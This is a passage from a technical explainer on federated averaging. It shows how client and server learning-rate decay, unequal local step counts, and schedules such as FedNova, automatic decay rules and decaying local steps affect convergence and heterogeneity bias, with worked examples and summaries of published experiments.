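The learning rate also has to be large enough to guarantee an error of order 1/T. The induction requires βμ > 1, where β is the numerator in η_t = β/(γ + t). A per-round rate of η_0/(1 + r) is roughly η_0E/(E + t) in local steps, so β is η_0E and the requirement becomes η_0Eμ > 1. The logistic regression in the experiments has a penalty of 0.0001‖w‖², which guarantees a curvature μ of only 0.0002. Even with η_0 = 1, E would have to be more than 5,000 local steps per round. The experimental schedule still satisfies the conditions for convergence if η_0 is small enough, but the proof does not guarantee the 1/T rate for it.

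Convergence can be slow if the learning rate's numerator is too small. In the two-client example with ten local steps, a rate of 0.1/r makes the error shrink like 1/r. With 0.01/r, the error shrinks only like r^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The theorem's numerator, 2/μ, avoids this slowdown but requires knowing μ, or at least a positive lower bound on it.

### Which learning rate has to decay

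Plain federated averaging has only the client learning rate to decay. If the server has its own learning rate, decaying only that rate does not help, because it does not move the fixed point. For example, if the two clients keep η = 0.1 and E = 10 while the server scales the change by 1/r in round r, each round multiplies the distance to 0.604 by 1 − 0.82/r. The model still converges to 0.604, but much more slowly.

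Charles and Konečný prove the corresponding results for quadratic losses with noisy gradients. If the client and server learning rates are both constant, the model reaches a neighbourhood of the surrogate loss's minimiser and keeps fluctuating there (Theorem 26). If only the server's rate decays, like 1/r, the fluctuations die out and the model converges to that minimiser, with a squared distance of order 1/r (Theorem 27). If both rates decay like 1/r, the model converges to w*, again with a squared distance of order 1/r (Theorem 29). These theorems assume bounded noise but not bounded gradients. But the noise bound leaves out the randomness of which clients take part, so the theorems are safe to apply only with full participation.

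"Both rates decay" is true in their notation but needs translating. Their server multiplies the average of the clients' summed gradients by a rate s, whereas the server learning rate as defined earlier multiplies the averaged change in the models, which already contains η. The two are related by

server learning rate = s/η,

and plain federated averaging has s = η. In Theorem 29, the client rate is eventually 1/(L(b + r)), with b = 3κ². The server's s is 3/(μ_r(b + r)), where μ_r is a lower bound on the curvature of the surrogate loss in round r and approaches Eμ. The ratio s/η therefore does not go to zero but levels off at 3κ/E. Measured as a factor on the averaged change, the server learning rate can stay constant, and only the client rate has to vanish.

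Lowering the rate η removes the heterogeneity bias, and lowering the rate s removes the scatter from noise. With exact gradients and full participation there is no scatter, so the model would converge to w* even if s stayed constant and only η went to zero. But as η shrinks, a client's E gradients all come from nearly the same point, so the local steps contribute less and a round approaches a single gradient step on F that takes E times as much computation.

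A user who needs only a certain accuracy can use a small enough constant client rate instead of decay. Charles and Konečný's bound on the bias is below a chosen tolerance if η is at most of order tolerance/(EL), with a factor that depends on how much the clients' minima and curvatures differ.

### Clients that take different numbers of steps

All of this assumes that every client takes the same number of local steps in a round. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the numbers differ, the model can converge to the wrong point even as η goes to zero. Its example has equally weighted clients with losses F_k(w) = ½‖w − e_k‖². These losses all have the same curvature, so with equal numbers of steps the model converges without bias to the plain average of the e_k at any learning rate.

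Now let client k take τ_k steps per round. It covers the fraction 1 − (1 − η)^τ_k of the distance to its own minimum, so the fixed point is

w̃ = Σ [1 − (1 − η)^τ_k] e_k / Σ [1 − (1 − η)^τ_k].

For small η, the fraction is close to ητ_k. The factor η cancels, and the limit is

w̃ → Σ τ_k e_k / Σ τ_k.

A client that takes four times as many steps gets four times the weight. This holds for smooth losses in general because, at a small learning rate η, client k moves by about −ητ_k∇F_k(w) over its τ_k local steps. The server therefore in effect minimises Σ p_kτ_kF_k instead of Σ p_kF_k. Reducing η shrinks every client's movement by the same factor, so the clients' relative weights stay the same.

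Clients often take unequal numbers of steps. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, each client makes a fixed number of passes over its own data, so its number of steps is proportional to the amount of data it holds. Its weight p_k is also proportional to that amount, so at small learning rates a client with twice as much data as another counts four times as much. Clients may also differ in how many steps they can finish before a deadline. Different client learning rates have a similar effect because they make some clients move further than others for the same gradients.

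Wang and colleagues repair the weights by dividing each client's change by its number of steps before averaging. Their method, FedNova, updates the model by

w ← w + τ_eff Σ p_k (w_k − w)/τ_k, with τ_eff = Σ p_kτ_k.

The factor τ_eff restores the usual size of the update. If all τ_k are equal, the method is the same as federated averaging.

The normalisation corrects the weights only in the limit of small η, so it complements a decaying rate rather than replacing it. Suppose two clients have curvature 1 and minima at 0 and 1, and the first takes 10 steps per round while the second takes 40. The solution is 0.5.

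| η | Fixed point, plain averaging | Fixed point, FedNova |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 0.274 |
| 0.01 | 0.776 | 0.464 |
| 0.001 | 0.798 | 0.496 |
| limit η → 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With plain averaging, lowering the rate makes the error larger. At η = 0.1 the second client has almost reached its minimum, so its extra steps barely move it, while at small rates each extra step moves it about as far as the earlier ones. FedNova's error instead disappears as the rate falls. At η = 0.1 it divides the second client's change by 40 although most of the later steps were tiny, and its fixed point is further from the solution than that of plain averaging.

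Wang and colleagues prove that FedNova makes the gradient of F small for smooth non-convex losses when the client learning rate is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. For plain averaging, they prove that an error remains which does not shrink with the learning rate. Its size depends on the gap between the intended and effective weights and on how much the clients' gradients differ.

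They illustrated this with 30 quadratic clients and a learning rate of 0.05, cut fivefold at rounds 600 and 900. When each client took its own fixed number of steps per round, between 1 and 96, plain averaging did not reach the solution despite the cuts. A gap also remained when they redrew every client's number of steps each round from a single distribution. They count this as the same failure, but it is better described as noise, because every client then takes the same number of steps on average and none is favoured in the long run. The random imbalances should fade if the rate keeps falling, but the two cuts only bring it down to 0.002.

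They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which they split unevenly among 16 clients. Two passes over the local data took between 16 and 408 steps, depending on the client. After 100 rounds with a decaying rate, plain averaging reached 60.7% test accuracy and FedNova 66.3%. When the clients used momentum, the figures were 65.3% and 73.3%. These runs were too short to show where either method would converge, but the results suggest that the wrong weights matter well before convergence.

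Unequal participation can distort the weights in the same way. Li and colleagues suggest that a server that uses the first m replies can treat them as a uniform sample of the clients. If faster phones reply more often, the sample is not uniform, and data from those phones get extra weight at every learning rate. No schedule for η can fix this, so the server would have to correct for how often each client takes part.

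## What the decay costs in speed

With a constant client learning rate, federated averaging can be fast or accurate, but not both. The table shows this for the two clients with curvatures 1 and 4 and minima at 0 and 1, each taking ten local steps per round. The correct solution is 0.8, and the last column gives the number of rounds needed to cut the distance to the fixed point by a factor of 100.

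| η | Fixed point | Its distance from the solution | Factor per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.196 | 0.177 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.778 | 0.022 | 0.785 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 0.798 | 0.002 | 0.975 | 185 |

For small η, the error is about 2.16η and the number of rounds is about 0.18/η, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes ten times as many rounds. A decaying rate starts at the top of this table and moves down it during training. How many extra rounds this takes depends on whether it is compared with a small constant rate or with gradient descent that takes one step per round.

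### Why local steps speed up convergence

Gradient descent is slow when the condition number is large, and local steps effectively reduce it. In a direction of curvature λ, a client that takes E local steps of size η covers the fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴱ of the distance to its own minimum in one round. With one step, this fraction is ηλ, which is proportional to the curvature. With many steps, it levels off at 1 in steep directions while it keeps growing in flat ones.

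For quadratic losses and η below 1/L, Charles and Konečný prove that the condition number of the surrogate loss is at most

κ̃ = (1 − (1 − ηL)ᴱ) / (1 − (1 − ημ)ᴱ).

This equals L/μ when E = 1 and decreases as η or E grows. But it stays close to L/μ until ηEL is around 1, when clients get most of the way to their own minima in the steepest directions. This levelling off improves the conditioning, but it also shifts weight from high-curvature clients to low-curvature ones, which moves the minimiser.

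Charles and Konečný also bound the error in terms of κ̃. With one parameter, if all the clients' minima lie within a distance C of some point, then

|w̃ − w*| ≤ 2C (√(L/μ) − √κ̃) / (√(L/μ) + √κ̃).

With more parameters, they prove the same bound with 8 in place of 2. In the example, C is ½ and L/μ is 4. The three learning rates in the table give κ̃ = 1.53, 3.51 and 3.95, so the error is at most 0.236, 0.033 and 0.003, respectively. These bounds are not far above the true values.

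The example has only one parameter, though, so its overall loss F has one curvature, 2.5, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 reaches the solution in one round. To see how many rounds local steps can save, we can add a second parameter on which the clients agree. Both clients' losses have curvature 0.01 in that direction and their minimum at 1. The condition number of F is now 250, and gradient descent with the best constant learning rate needs 576 rounds to cut the error 100-fold.

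The clients now use η = 0.1, and the server uses its best constant learning rate. With E = 10, the surrogate loss has a condition number of 83, and the same reduction takes 190 rounds. With E = 100, the condition number is 10.5 and the reduction takes 24 rounds; with E = 1,000, they are 1.6 and about 3. The first parameter settles 0.196 from its solution for E = 10 and 0.300, the maximum possible, for the two larger values. Ten local steps therefore save about two thirds as many rounds as 1,000 steps do, with about two thirds of the error.

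Server momentum gives some of the same benefit without moving the minimiser. In the rates that Charles and Konečný list, heavy-ball momentum replaces κ by √κ. In this example, that would reduce the 576 rounds of gradient descent to about 36, and the 24 rounds with E = 100 to about 7. With momentum, local steps would therefore reduce the number of rounds by a factor of about 5 instead of 24.

### Convergence rates with exact gradients

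With exact gradients and a constant learning rate, gradient descent (E = 1) converges linearly to the solution. Federated averaging with E above 1 also converges linearly, but to the wrong point. With a learning rate proportional to 1/t, it converges to the solution, but more slowly, and its distance from the solution after T steps is of order 1/T.

The next table shows approximately how many rounds each of the three needs to get within a given distance of the solution in the one-parameter example, starting from w = 0. The second column uses the best constant rate for each distance.

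| Distance | E = 10, best constant η | E = 10, η = 0.1/r | E = 1, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65 | 37 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 860 | 361 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 10,800 | 3,600 | 32 |

A decaying learning rate reaches a given accuracy in fewer rounds than a constant one. To get within ε of the solution, a constant rate has to be of order ε from the start, so training takes about (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds. With a decaying rate, training takes only about 1/ε rounds, because the model covers most of the distance while the rate is still large.

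Federated averaging with a decaying learning rate converges much more slowly than gradient descent. Each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the total number of rounds by ten with decay, but adds only eight rounds with gradient descent. A round with E = 10 also takes ten times as much computation as a round of gradient descent.

A cleverer schedule would not help much here. Let e be the distance by which the model is below the solution. For small η, a round changes it to about

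e − 25ηe + 54η².

The second term is the progress toward the solution and the third is the harm from drift. The best choice is η = 25e/108, which leaves e − 2.89e². If the server could somehow choose this rate in every round, the distance after r rounds would be about 0.35/r, and the simple schedule 0.1/r already achieves 0.36/r. Choosing the best rate round by round is also the best overall plan, because for η below ¼ a model that starts a round closer to the solution also ends it closer. The 1/r rate is therefore a limit of the algorithm itself when it starts from this side. (A model that starts above 0.8 has to pass the solution on its way to the fixed point, so one exactly chosen rate could land on it.)

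The excess loss is proportional to the squared distance, so in this example it falls like 1/r². This is faster than the 1/T rate guaranteed by Li and colleagues' Theorem 1, which must also hold for noisy gradients.

### With noisy gradients the penalty is smaller

Gradient descent loses its linear rate once the gradients are noisy. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (Woodworth, Patel and Srebro, 2020) proves that for μ-strongly convex losses, the worst-case excess loss is at least of order σ²/(μNT). Here σ² is the noise variance, N is the number of clients and T is the number of gradients each client computes. The bound holds for a broad class of methods that includes gradient descent and federated averaging. A 1/T rate is therefore normal when gradients are noisy, and a decaying schedule is a standard way to achieve it.

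How much this helps depends on which error is larger. Suppose each gradient in the one-parameter example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the learning rate in round r is 0.1/r. The random scatter of the shared model is then about 0.11/√r, and the error from the clients' differences is about 0.36/r. After about ten rounds the scatter is larger, and the clients' differences matter less and less from then on.

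With a thousand copies of each client, the scatter is about 32 times smaller and the heterogeneity error is the same. The two errors then become equal only after about 10,000 rounds, and until then decay causes nearly its full slowdown. Sampling clients makes noise a larger share of the error again, because it adds scatter of order 1/√r.

### Choosing the size of the schedule

A 1/t schedule is slow if its numerator is too small, as the rate of 0.01/r showed earlier. Suppose η_t = β/t. In a direction of curvature λ, step t multiplies what remains of the initial error by 1 − βλ/t, so over t steps that error shrinks like t^(−βλ), which is slow when βλ is small. If a user sets β = 1 because they believe the smallest curvature is 1, but it is really 0.1, the error shrinks like t^(−0.1), and reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps.

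In the two-parameter example, the schedule 0.1/r works well for the first parameter but is far too slow for the second, which is the flat direction. The error in that direction shrinks like r^(−0.01), so halving it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds.

The schedule of Li and colleagues avoids this because its numerator is 2/μ, which is 200 here. An offset of 8κ = 3,200 steps in the denominator keeps the first steps from being too large. With E = 10, the error in the flat direction takes about 2,900 rounds to fall 100-fold, five times as many as gradient descent needs. The first parameter is then still 0.014 from its solution.

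This sensitivity also appears in stochastic approximation, the general theory of iterations with noise and shrinking steps. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (2020) finds that steps of the form ε/(k + K) give the best rate, O(1/k), only if ε is above a threshold that grows as the contraction weakens. *Multi-level stochastic approximation algorithms* (2013) imposes the condition 2λγ₀ > 1 on steps γ₀/p, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the problem.

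Without noise, the distance in federated averaging shrinks like 1/t only if βμ > 1. With noise, the squared distance can shrink no faster than 1/t, and βμ > ½ is enough to reach that rate because the squared initial error shrinks like t^(−2βμ).

It is safer to choose β too large than too small. With a rate of c/r and ten local steps, the long-run distance in the one-parameter example is

54c²/(25c − 1) · 1/r

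for c above 0.04. The best value is c = 0.08, which gives 0.35/r. Raising c to 0.2 increases this to 0.54/r, but lowering it to 0.02 changes the rate to 1/√r.

A user who does not know μ can let the rate decay more slowly, like t^(−a) with a between ½ and 1, and return the average of the models over the run. *Adaptivity of averaged stochastic gradient descent to local strong convexity* (2013) notes that this needs no estimate of μ, whereas steps of C/t require C > 1/μ.

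For quadratic losses, the heterogeneity bias of the averaged model shrinks like t^(−a), although averaging does not remove it. The squared bias therefore falls faster than 1/t, so with noisy gradients the slower decay does not reduce accuracy in the long run. With exact gradients, the slower decay gives worse final accuracy than a well-chosen 1/t schedule.

### How many local steps to take

In the analysis of Li and colleagues, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy first falls and then rises with E. If m clients take part in each round, it is roughly proportional to

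(1 + 1/m)EG² + (Σ p_k²σ_k² + LΓ + κG²)/E + G².

The number of local steps needed includes a drift term proportional to E² and other terms that don't depend on E, which come from noise, client differences and the starting distance. Each round has E local steps, so dividing by E gives the number of rounds. The drift term then grows in proportion to E, while the other terms shrink in proportion to 1/E.

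Ignoring numerical constants, the best E is the square root of

(Σ p_k²σ_k² + LΓ + κG²) / ((1 + 1/m)G²),

which is at least √(κ/2), or 7 for a condition number of 100. Li and colleagues also conclude that E must not exceed the order of √T, since otherwise the drift term in their bound, E²G²/T, does not go to zero.

It would be a mistake to choose E from this formula. For one thing, a larger Γ increases the recommended E, so with G fixed the formula advises more local steps when the clients disagree more. More importantly, it describes an upper bound and not the algorithm. In the one-parameter example with exact gradients, the best schedule of the form c/r gives a distance of about

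0.384 (1 − 1/E) · 1/r.

This distance is 0.19/r for two local steps, 0.35/r for ten, and never more than 0.384/r. Above E = 1, more local steps can at most double the number of rounds needed, because the best client rate falls like 1/E, so the clients travel about as far in a round as before. The drift term in the theorem allows a squared distance of order E/r, but the true squared distance is of order 1/r².

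The formula does not describe neural networks well either. In McMahan and colleagues' MNIST experiment with two digits per client, the number of rounds needed first rose and then fell as local work increased, whereas the formula predicts a fall followed by a rise.

### A small client rate with a large server rate

If the bias comes from the client learning rate, one can try making that rate very small and having the server scale up the averaged change to compensate. The next table shows the results for the two-parameter example with E = 100 and the best constant server rate for each client rate. It lists the condition number of the surrogate loss, the number of rounds needed to cut the distance to the fixed point 100-fold, and, in the last column, the fixed point's distance from the solution.

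| Client rate | Server rate | Condition number | Rounds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 24 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 81 | 187 | 0.192 |
| 0.001 | 9.4 | 213 | 490 | 0.024 |
| 0.0001 | 81 | 246 | 566 | 0.002 |
| limit 0 | no limit | 250 | 576 | 0 |

Decaying the learning rate removes the error but slows convergence. Clients that barely move compute all their gradients at nearly the same point, so a round approaches a single gradient step on F. With exact gradients, 99 of the 100 local steps are then wasted. With noisy gradients, the extra steps still help somewhat, because averaging E independent samples divides the noise variance by E. The method then amounts to minibatch SGD with a large batch.

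Woodworth and colleagues point out that with two well-chosen rates, the method is always at least as good as both plain federated averaging and minibatch SGD, since it includes both as special cases. They left open whether some setting in between could beat both, and the question was still open in Glasgow, Yuan and Ma's *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective* (2021). In the table, the intermediate settings gain little speed for the error they leave. A client rate of 0.001 takes 15% fewer rounds than gradient descent but leaves an error of 0.024.

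Changing the settings during the run reduces the total from 576 rounds to 25 in this example. After 24 rounds with a client rate of 0.1, the second parameter has covered at least 99% of its initial distance to the solution. One round of gradient descent with a rate of 0.4 then moves the first parameter exactly to its solution. But the example is unusually favourable, because the clients disagree only in the steep direction, where gradient descent is fast. If the local steps had left a bias in the flat direction, gradient descent would have needed hundreds of rounds to remove it.

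### Lower bounds on what local steps can achieve

Lower bounds show whether a better analysis or better tuning could avoid the cost on every problem. The usual comparison is with minibatch SGD, in which each client also computes E gradients per round but computes all of them at the shared model. For convex losses that need not be strongly convex, Woodworth and colleagues show that its expected excess loss after R rounds is at most of order

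LD²/R + σD/√(NER),

where D is the initial distance from the solution. No measure of heterogeneity appears, because the averaged gradient has the right expected value however different the clients are.

For federated averaging with a constant rate, Glasgow and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains the term

(Lζ*²D⁴)^(1/3) / R^(2/3)

once R is large, where ζ* is the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the solution. It falls more slowly than 1/R and does not contain E, so extra local steps cannot reduce it. Woodworth and colleagues had already shown that federated averaging cannot beat minibatch SGD in the worst case unless ζ*² is below about L²D²/R, a threshold that gets stricter as training gets longer.

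A rough calculation explains the exponent. Let h = ηE. After R rounds, the excess loss in a very flat direction is about D²/(hR), which shrinks as h grows. In a steep direction where the clients' curvatures differ, the bias adds about Lh²ζ*², which grows with h. The sum is smallest when h³ is about D²/(LRζ*²), and substituting this value gives the term above. The hard problem of Glasgow and colleagues includes such a steep direction, where half the clients have twice the curvature of the other half and the two halves pull in opposite directions, as in the one-parameter example.

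A separate server rate does not avoid the problem either. Patel and colleagues prove that for any constant client and server rates and any E ≥ 2, the excess loss on some convex quadratic problems with exact gradients is at least of order LD²/R. This holds even when the clients share a minimiser and there is no bias. Gradient descent with one step per round achieves the same order.

These bounds assume that the rates stay constant during the run, so they do not directly cover decay. But Patel and colleagues also prove a bound of order

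LD²/R² + σD/√(NER)

for a broad class of methods under any schedule, again even if the clients share a minimiser. Minibatch SGD with acceleration, a form of momentum, achieves it. If all one knows about the clients' differences is a bound on ζ*, no schedule for federated averaging can have a better worst-case guarantee than this simpler method.

Woodworth and colleagues also tested logistic regression on MNIST, because real problems need not be as bad as the worst case. Each of 25 clients had a different pair of digits to tell apart, one even and one odd, and the researchers mixed in varying amounts of data from all the pairs. With the best constant rate for each setting, federated averaging did worse than minibatch SGD unless ζ* was very small and E was large. This is only one convex problem, but it suggests that the lower bounds apply beyond artificial examples.

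Local steps do have a proven advantage when the clients' gradients are nearly the same everywhere. For this case, Woodworth and colleagues replace the term LD²/R with LD²/(ER), which shrinks in proportion to the number of local steps, and add a heterogeneity term that is small if the gradients differ little enough. For quadratic losses, though, the gradients can stay this close everywhere only if all clients have the same curvature, and then there is no bias for decay to remove.

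Similar curvature across clients may be enough to give federated averaging an advantage. In Patel's thesis, the lower bound for clients whose Hessians differ by at most τ contains τD²/R + LD²/(ER) in place of LD²/R. If τ is much smaller than L, this bound allows local steps to save many rounds. Patel and colleagues conjecture that federated averaging beats minibatch SGD when τ, ζ*, the noise and the variation of the curvature from place to place are all small. They support this with an analysis of strongly convex quadratic losses but do not prove the general case.

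## Learning-rate schedules in experiments and in use

A training run stops after a finite number of rounds, perhaps long before the heterogeneity bias limits its accuracy. The most directly relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards, so their accuracy figures are outdated, but their comparisons between schedules are still informative.

### Fixed points in practice

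Measuring a fixed point requires training until the model stops moving. Malekmohammadi and colleagues could do this for two convex problems with synthetic data. For least squares, with 25 clients and 100 parameters, they calculated the fixed point from its formula. For logistic regression, with 10 clients, they trained for 6,000 rounds. In both cases, raising either η or E sped up the early rounds but led to a higher final loss. These problems test the formula more than the effect of non-IID data, because all clients drew inputs from one distribution and shared one labelling rule, so their data differed only by sampling error.

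Their neural networks behaved differently. On MNIST, split among 20 clients, a convolutional network with about 12,000 parameters did much worse with one local step per round than with 100. The one-step network was probably just undertrained, since it took a hundredth as many steps in total at the same learning rate. On a fifth of CIFAR-10, a network with about 800,000 parameters showed no trade-off between fast early progress and a low final loss, but they suspected that training was still at an early stage when it ended.

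The same study tested decay on FedProx, in which each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the shared model. A larger step size means a weaker penalty. On the two convex problems, FedProx with a constant step size settled at a wrong point within a few hundred rounds. With a step size proportional to 1/t, it was slower but reached the solution. It did not reach the solution with schedules that fell too fast or too slowly. On the MNIST network, large step sizes gave the best results.

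### The number of local steps under a decaying rate

Li and colleagues measured how the number of local steps affects convergence speed when the learning rate decays. They trained a logistic regression on four datasets, each divided among 100 clients, and counted the rounds needed to reach a target loss. Two datasets were versions of MNIST with two digits per client, one with equal amounts of data per client and one with very unequal amounts. The other two were synthetic, also with unequal amounts. In each round r, 30 clients took part, using a learning rate of 0.1/(1 + r).

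| Dataset | Target loss | Lowest loss found | Target above lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unequal amounts | 0.29 | 0.259 | 12% |
| MNIST, equal amounts | 0.50 | 0.343 | 46% |
| Synthetic, milder differences | 0.95 | 0.800 | 19% |
| Synthetic, stronger differences | 1.15 | 1.075 | 7% |

On the three unequal datasets, the number of rounds needed to reach the target loss first fell and then rose as E increased, as the paper's bound predicts. This pattern did not appear on the equal version of MNIST, and the paper does not explain why. Training may have reached the target there before client drift mattered, because that target was by far the easiest relative to the lowest loss found.

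The fall at small E also supports the theory less than it seems to, because every E had the same schedule. The rates of the first 1,000 rounds add up to only 7.5 times the initial rate, so with E = 1 those rounds move the model about as far as seven or eight steps at the initial rate. More local steps partly make up for a schedule whose steps are too small for E = 1, and a larger initial rate might have done the same. All these runs used decay, so they do not show how much accuracy a constant rate would have lost.

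### Tuning the client and server rates

Charles and Konečný compared constant rates on more realistic federated tasks, including recognising handwritten characters (FEMNIST, 3,400 clients), classifying photographs (CIFAR-100, 500 clients) and predicting the next character in Shakespeare (715 clients). In each round, 10 clients took ten local steps. The server averaged the clients' gradient sums and applied its own rate s, so the client rate η could be zero, which gives minibatch SGD.

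They first held s at 0.01 and varied the client rate η. On CIFAR-100, η = 0.01 gave the lowest training loss at first, but 0.001 later overtook it, and even η = 0 ended at a comparable level. Setting η = 1 gave a clearly worse loss. The gaps were much smaller on FEMNIST and Shakespeare. So the choice of η affected where training ended up on these non-convex problems, much as it does for quadratics.

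When s was equal to η, as in plain federated averaging, the ranking of the client rates on CIFAR-100 changed, and η = 0.1 beat η = 0.01 for most of the run. Here a smaller client rate also shrinks the server's step, and the slower progress can hide the benefit of a smaller bias.

They then tuned s separately for each η, over nine values from 0.001 to 10. Training with large client rates was still faster at first. Small rates caught up or did better later, but this could take many thousands of rounds. On all three tasks, minibatch SGD matched the larger client rates only near the end of training. Charles and Konečný concluded that in realistic training the bias may be "only an asymptotic concern".

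Two further tasks used Stack Overflow posts split across more than 340,000 clients, with Yogi, a relative of Adam, as the server's optimiser. For next-word prediction with a recurrent network, larger client rates gave a lower loss throughout, although the gap narrowed. For predicting a post's tags with logistic regression, smaller client rates were better throughout. This was the only convex task of the five, and the only one on which smaller client rates were better from the start.

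### An automatic decay rule

Because large client learning rates work better early in training and small ones work better late, Charles and Konečný proposed lowering the rate when progress stops.

1. Before training, each participating client computes the loss of the shared model on its own data and sends this number to the server along with its update.
2. The server averages these losses over the clients and over the last 100 rounds, because the clients change from round to round.
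3. If this average has failed to improve on its previous minimum by at least 0.0001 for 100 rounds in a row, the server multiplies η by 0.1 and s by 0.9.
4. It then makes no further cut for 100 rounds. It also makes none in the first 100 rounds of training.

Because the two factors differ, each cut raises the server learning rate, s/η, ninefold. The clients travel a tenth as far in a round, but the shared model's step shrinks much less. The rule therefore gradually turns federated averaging into minibatch SGD. It does little to reduce scatter from gradient noise or client sampling, because that scatter depends mainly on s.

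They tested the rule on all five tasks, starting each from the largest client rate among 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 that did not diverge. On FEMNIST and Shakespeare, the rule did better than the best constant client rate almost immediately and stayed at least as good. On CIFAR-100, it started from a poor rate, 1, but eventually reached about the same loss as the best constant rate. On next-word prediction, it matched the best constant rate. On tag prediction, it started from a rate of 100, which did badly when held constant, and reached a loss at least as low as any constant rate did.

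The main benefit is therefore not having to tune the client rate. The server rate still needed tuning for each task, and the comparison covers only training loss, not accuracy on new data.

Mo, Chen and colleagues tested the bias more directly in *Two-Dimensional Learning Rate Decay*. They trained two models on two clients at a constant rate of 0.01. Late in training, they set the rate of every local step except the first to zero, which turns the method into ordinary gradient descent with small batches. Test accuracy rose from 59% to 65% for a support vector machine, a convex classifier, and from 54% to 61% for a small convolutional network. The remaining step kept its rate, so the scatter from gradient noise should have stayed about the same. The gains therefore most likely came from removing the heterogeneity bias, at least for the convex model.

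Their full method makes this switch in stages. The server adds up the inner products of successive updates to the shared model, which are positive while the model moves steadily in one direction and tend to be negative once it bounces around a point. Each time the sum turns negative, the clients reduce their later local steps further, and after the fifth time they take only one step per round. With 12 clients and four tasks, accuracy was 3.3% to 15.2% higher than with a constant rate.

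### Decaying the number of local steps

*Faster Federated Learning with Decaying Number of Local SGD Steps* (Mills, Hu and Min, 2023) keeps the learning rate η constant and instead reduces E, the number of local steps. This also removes the bias, which is zero at E = 1 for any learning rate.

With exact gradients, reducing E is much faster than decaying the rate. In the two-client example with η = 0.1, two rounds with E = 10 followed by 19 with E = 1 bring the model within 0.001 of the solution, while the schedule η = 0.1/r takes 361 rounds. But reducing E can't replace a decaying rate entirely, because with noisy gradients a constant η leaves the model scattered around the solution.

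Mills and colleagues derive their schedule from a convergence bound and a formula for the time per round. A round takes as long as downloading and uploading the model plus running E local steps. More local steps reduce communication, but the drift term in the bound grows as E². Minimising the bound for a given running time W gives a best E proportional to W^(−1/3). The bound does not prove that the bias disappears, because a positive error term remains even at E = 1.

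They tested three schedules, where E_0 is the initial number of steps:

- E_0/r^(1/3) in round r, rounded up.
- E_0 times the cube root of the current training loss divided by the initial one, also rounded up.
- A single cut to E_0/10 when the validation error stops falling.

For comparison, they ran constant settings, one step per round, and the corresponding schedules for the learning rate η, with square roots in place of cube roots. The constant runs lasted 10,000 rounds. They simulated training time on real devices using the speed of a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and a typical 4G connection. The table shows how long a round takes under their assumptions, and how many local steps the first schedule used relative to a constant E.

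| Task | E_0 | Communication per round | Computation per round at E_0 | Steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 60 | 0.08 s | 0.3 s | 21% |
| FEMNIST | 80 | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10 s | 15.5 s | 9% |
| Shakespeare | 80 | 1.3 s | 120 s | 74% |

The saving is small on Shakespeare because the comparison holds running time fixed. Computation takes almost all of that time, so shorter rounds mostly allow more rounds in the same time. So communication isn't always the bottleneck.

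All three schedules matched or improved on the validation accuracy of a constant E. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where the first schedule was over 18% more accurate with less than a tenth of the steps. That schedule also lowered the training loss on CIFAR-100 and FEMNIST. On the other two tasks, any form of decay changed the training loss less. Reducing E and η together slowed training too much.

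It is less clear whether removing the bias caused these gains. The first schedule still gives three or four local steps in round 10,000, and with E_0 = 50 it would reach one local step only after 125,000 rounds. At most 5% of the clients took part in each round, so taking fewer local steps also reduced the scatter from sampling them. Overfitting may matter too. Taking one step per round eventually overtook the constant setting in validation accuracy on every task, but Mills and colleagues report a similar crossing in training loss only for Shakespeare. The bias concerns the training loss, so it cannot explain why a model would fit the training data better but new data worse.

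### Schedules in recent federated work

Recent federated experiments use different schedules, and the 1/t decay from the convergence theorem is not the default. *Federated Loss Exploration for Improved Convergence on Non-IID Data* (2025) gives a single client rate of 0.0003 for 500 rounds. *HeteRo-Select* (2025) recommends lowering the rate linearly from 0.05 to 0.025, with the same schedule for all clients. A variant that gave some clients larger rates was less accurate and needed more rounds. Halving the rate only about halves the bias, though it may still help reduce noise. *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems* (2025) combines a rate of 0.01 with a decay factor of 0.8 over 100 rounds. If applied every round, this factor would cut the rate to about 1% of its initial value after 20 rounds and nearly stop training.

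*FedSWA* (2025) instead lowers the rate within each round, to roughly 37% of its starting value by the last local step if there are many steps. It proves an upper bound on client drift that is a third of the bound for a constant rate. But the rate returns to its full value at the start of the next round, so the bias does not vanish. For small steps, the leading term of the bias falls by about 37%, because the learning rates within a round add up to about 37% less than they would at a constant rate.

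Choosing learning rates from short trials can also lead to a larger bias, because short trials favour fast early progress. *FedZMG* (2026) tests 81 pairs of client and server rates for 50 rounds each, then uses the best pair for 1,000 rounds. The client rate that performs best after 50 rounds may not be the best one after 1,000.

### Language models with infrequent averaging

The largest models trained with local steps today are language models that use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Each participant is a cluster of processors, perhaps a whole data centre, that trains its own copy of the model, called a replica. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo back to federated learning. The inner learning rate corresponds to the client rate and the outer learning rate to the server rate. The replicas usually take their inner steps with AdamW, a variant of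 Adam, and keep its running averages between rounds. The outer step uses Nesterov momentum. The original *DiLoCo* (2023) averaged only once every 500 steps and tested both IID and non-IID data.

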